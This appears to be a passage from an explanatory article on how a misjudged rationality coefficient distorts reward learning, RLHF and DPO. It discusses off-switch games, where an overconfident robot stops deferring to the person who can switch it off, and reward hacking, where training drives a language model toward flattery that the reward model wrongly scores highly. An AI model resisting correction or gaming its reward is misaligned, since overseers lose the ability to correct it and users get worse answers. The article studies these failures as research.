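| 1 (correct) | 73% | declines | buys, gains 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.3% | buys, loses 1.69 | buys, gains 0.33 |

The gains and losses are averages over people with the same three lunches, using the correct probability of 73%.

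Overestimation can do far more damage here. A learner that is too cautious about noodle cards misses out on at most the prize of 1. The learner with β̂ = 5 would buy a noodle card that loses 100 if Ana prefers soup, and would lose 26 on average. It would also turn down a soup card that pays 100 if she prefers soup and loses 1 if she doesn't, although that card is worth 26 on average.

Gans recommends training programs to give accurate probabilities and weighing the consequences of errors afterwards, so that the same predictions can be used for many decisions. If the scale is fixed and β̂ is wrong, the probabilities are inaccurate, and the error carries over into every decision based on them.

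### Deferring to people

A program that isn't sure what someone wants can also let them decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is unsure how much a person would value its plan. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. A perfectly rational person stops only bad plans, so waiting is never worse than the other two options. A person who makes mistakes might stop a good plan, which can make waiting worse than acting. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

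If the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution, its incentive to wait is

variance × average slope of the approval curve − |mean| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The approval curve gives the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, given the plan's true value. The robot has more reason to wait for the person's decision when it is uncertain about that value, and less reason when the person interferes at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the robot knows the person's rationality coefficient, and leave misspecification to later work.

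A small example shows how a wrong rationality coefficient β can affect a robot's choice. A robot plans to swap Ana's soup for noodles. It believes there is an 80% chance that the swap is worth 1 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −1, so acting at once is worth 0.6 on average. The robot could instead wait for Ana to allow or block the swap. If she judges it correctly with probability q = σ(β), waiting is worth q − 0.2 on average. The robot should wait only if q is above 80%, its own confidence that the swap is good for her.

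If the person's true rationality is β* = 1, she is right 73% of the time and the robot should act without waiting for her. A robot that assumes β̂ = 5 waits and loses 0.07. If β* = 5, she is right 99.3% of the time, and a robot that assumes β̂ = 1 loses 0.19 by not waiting. For a given belief about the plan, underestimating β makes a robot too quick to act without waiting for the person.

But the robot may have formed that belief from Ana's earlier choices, using the same coefficient. If its prior was even and Ana has chosen noodles at k more lunches than the alternative, it assigns probability σ(β̂k) to its plan being right. It expects her to judge the plan correctly with probability σ(β̂), so it waits if k is less than 1 and acts if k is more than 1, whatever the value of β̂. A higher coefficient makes the robot trust Ana's next decision more, but it also makes the robot more confident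 in what it learned from her earlier ones, and the two effects cancel.

If a robot overestimates the rationality of the people it learned from, and makes no offsetting error about whoever holds its off switch, it becomes too sure of its plan and stops waiting for that person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with too much confidence in its estimates will be hard to correct, and one with too little will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to several models of limited rationality. It finds that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what people with limited rationality want.

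A strong prior also prevents the cancellation. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that can either follow a person's orders or do what it infers the person would prefer. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. It also compares two robots that have the wrong rationality coefficient. A robot that acts on the maximum likelihood estimate behaves exactly as it would with the correct coefficient, because the error only rescales its estimate. A robot that acts on the average of its posterior may behave differently, because the coefficient determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

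Suppose a robot starts out 90% sure that Ana prefers soup, and she orders noodles. If the robot assumes β̂ = 1, it is still 77% sure that she prefers soup, so it brings her soup. If it assumes β̂ = 5, it becomes 94% sure that she prefers noodles, so it obeys. On average, the first robot loses 0.89 in reward by disobeying if β* is 5, and the second loses 0.54 by obeying if β* is 1.

Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may prefer maximum likelihood for its robustness. A maximum likelihood robot would bring noodles at any β̂, but only because it ignores the prior. If β* = 1 and the prior is accurate, noodles are the wrong choice. The robustness also requires that the robot can rescale its estimate of the weights freely. Milli and colleagues note that if the weights are unlimited, no maximum likelihood estimate exists after a single order, because larger weights always make the order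 more probable. They therefore limit the length of the weight vector. Whenever an estimate reaches that limit, the robot can't rescale it freely, and a wrong β̂ can change its direction again.

### Weighing a learned reward against a fixed cost

Many programs add a learned reward to a cost that someone has set by hand. The size of the reward then matters, even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose Ana likes noodles better by 1 and β* = 1. The noodle stall charges a delivery fee, which the program measures in the same units as her true reward:

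| Assumed coefficient β̂ | Inferred gap | Highest fee the program would pay | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All three programs correctly infer that Ana prefers noodles, but two of them can still order the wrong dish. At a fee of 0.5, the program with β̂ = 5 orders soup, and she misses out on a gain of 0.5. At a fee of 3, the program with β̂ = 0.2 orders noodles, and she is 2 worse off. As with the grid operator's estimates of household costs, underestimating β is the more dangerous error because it can inflate the inferred reward without limit.

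The same error could make a driverless car reckless. In one possible design, programmers set a fixed penalty for running a red light, and the car learns from passengers how much they value a quick trip. If β̂ is five times too low, the car learns that saving time is five times as valuable as it is. If the car instead learned how much passengers value caution, and the programmers set the reward for speed, the same error would make it too cautious.

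### Staying close to a reference model

In RLHF, the fixed cost is usually a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is typically the language model as it was before this stage of training. Training maximises

average inferred reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. The number λ is the KL coefficient. Kang gives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

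π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r̂(answer)/λ),

where r̂ is the inferred reward. With a free scale and plenty of data, r̂ is β*/β̂ times the true reward. Putting this into the formula shows that a wrong rationality coefficient has the same effect as using the correct one and multiplying λ by β̂/β*.

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, one answer is truly better by 1, β* = 1 and λ = 0.5:

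| Assumed coefficient β̂ | Equivalent λ | Share of the better answer | Loss on the regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.06 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 88% | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 60% | 0.13 |

The last column uses a formula from Kang's paper, in which the loss is λ times the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the ideal one.

When the reward scale is fixed, overestimating β makes a learner overconfident. The effect reverses when the scale is free, because overestimating β then shrinks the learned rewards, so training changes the policy less. Underestimating β makes training change the policy more.

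The table makes aggressive training look fairly harmless, but only because the reward model ranks both answers correctly. Developers use the penalty because reward models can be badly wrong about unusual answers. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers is empty flattery, with a true reward of −5. Half of the others are good, with a reward of 1, and half are poor, with a reward of 0. At the correct scale, the reward model scores the good and poor answers accurately but gives the flattery 3. With λ = 0.5 again, the result is:

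| Assumed coefficient β̂ | Good answers | Flattery | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | −5.0 |
| 1 (correct) | 87% | 1% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.03% | 0.60 |

Overestimating β makes the language model improve less than it could, but underestimating it makes the model write almost nothing except outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, even if such outputs were rare before training.

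### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, the loss is

−ln σ(λm),

where the margin m measures how much more strongly the new policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference policy does. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, point out that the loss depends only on the product λm. If we include the rationality coefficient, the product becomes β̂λm, so a developer who doubles β̂ and halves λ has changed nothing. DPO normally leaves β̂ out, and λ does both jobs.

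If the annotators are noisier than DPO implicitly assumes, with β* = 0.2 rather than β̂ = 1, DPO behaves as though λ were five times as large, and the policy stays closer to the reference. This effect is sensible when the data are poor, although it is unintended.

The equivalence is exact only if the training data contain enough answers to each comparison to reveal how often people prefer one option. Many datasets have only one label per pair. A flexible model can then keep lowering the loss by increasing the margin, so the final margin depends on when training stops. Qu and colleagues show that the loss responds less to changes as λm grows, so λ also affects how quickly training slows down.

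### What happens in language model training

Researchers often train language models with several values of λ. Because a uniform error in β is equivalent to a change in λ, these experiments also indicate what such an error would do.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used an online form of DPO to train a model to write stories, with a smaller judge comparing newly written stories. They measured quality with a larger judge they had trained on Reddit votes. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the highest quality rating from 357 to 1,122 on a scale like the one used for chess players. A β̂ fifty times too low would have had the same effect on the loss, so underestimation would have helped here. The improvement wasn't perfectly steady, since a λ of 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

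In *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025), a small model trained with a variant of DPO did best at 0.01. The paper attributes this to larger values limiting how much the model could learn from the comparisons.

A lower λ isn't always better, however. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested three values and got the best final results from the middle one, 0.03, on benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, though it changed the strength of its exploration bonus along with λ. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) found no significant relationship between λ and the win rate (p = 0.133) in a family of related methods. How well training had minimised its loss predicted the win rate much better.

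Real training may never reach the ideal policy that the formula describes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two schedules that should lead to the same ideal policy at every stage. One lowered λ in steps, and the other periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. Lowering λ worked better than keeping it fixed, but replacing the reference policy worked better still.

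The size of the reward affects the speed of training even without a KL penalty. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) models training as continuous gradient ascent on the average reward, under which multiplying every reward by five makes the policy follow the same path five times as fast. A learner that overestimates β infers smaller rewards, so its policy would look undertrained if training stopped after the usual number of steps.

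Scoring errors that differ between answers can change how the policy learns. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre answers that it already gives often. Scoring those answers too low can therefore speed up learning, while scoring a bad answer as mediocre can slow it down, even if the best answer still has the highest score.

These experiments mostly use other language models to judge quality, and those models can miss flaws. In one of the main runs by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its highest-rated stage began with the same line. Developers who lower λ until the judge's ratings stop rising may be training the policy to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as to write better stories.

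### What tuning can correct

A developer can correct a uniform error without knowing β*. The ideal policy depends only on λβ̂/β*, so if β̂ is five times too high, making λ five times smaller cancels the error. The developer can find the right λ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best results on held-out prompts, provided that the test measures true quality.

Another solution is to limit the KL divergence directly instead of choosing λ. The best policy within a given limit is the same if all the rewards are five times larger, so a uniform error has no effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* suggests how to set the limit. If the limit is K and the reward model has learned from M comparisons, the possible improvement in true reward is at most

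s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of true reward across answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies a little less than twice the divergence. Beyond that, the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

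Calibrating the reward model on more comparisons is less useful for this purpose. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) divides each model's scores by a single positive number, chosen so that the rescaled scores best predict 11,026 held-out comparisons. This corrects scores that are too far apart or too close together to match people's choices. But the choices identify only the product of β* and the true reward gap, so the calibrated scores still don't measure how much people care.

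No single λ can cancel an error that varies by prompt. Suppose annotators judge mathematics with a coefficient of 5 and poetry with a coefficient of 0.2, and the learner assumes 1 for both. The better of two answers is always better by 1, and the ideal policy would give it 88% of the time:

| λ | Better answer in mathematics | Better answer in poetry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 60% |
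| 2.5 | 88% | 52% |

Whichever value the developer picks, training will push too hard on mathematics, not hard enough on poetry, or both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same problem with calibration, where one score may indicate different quality for a coding question and a creative writing prompt. It adds that scores drift as the policy improves, so a correction that worked early in training may stop working later.

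Some methods adjust λ during training. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Qu et al., 2026) describes two: β-DPO, which adjusts λ according to the quality of the comparisons, and ε-DPO, which adjusts it for each sample. The paper tests both on two models with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. ε-DPO beat ordinary DPO by 0.4 and 2.2 percentage points, but β-DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both models. The paper's own method, which adjusts λ to keep the average λm near a target, gained 3.5 and 4.9 points. It uses one λ for each batch of prompts, so it doesn't correct for differences between prompts in the same batch.

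Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, removes differences in reward scale between prompts. It generates several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a wrong coefficient multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by the same number, the division cancels the multiplication. Raychev and colleagues found this in their own code, where a bonus that doubled the reward for correct answers to some prompts had almost no effect on training.

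The division also removes real differences in scale. A prompt whose answers are all about equally good then influences training as much as one whose answers differ widely, and the reward model's small errors become the main signal for that prompt. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both are correct. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who didn't win that year.

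Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain the reward model is and give the same reward to answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. On tests of mathematics and instruction following, policies trained on these grouped rewards were never significantly worse than those trained on the raw scores, and were often much better. In another test, they added a reward for style to a reward for following instructions. Training on the raw sum produced stylish answers that followed instructions less well, and grouping the rewards largely prevented this.
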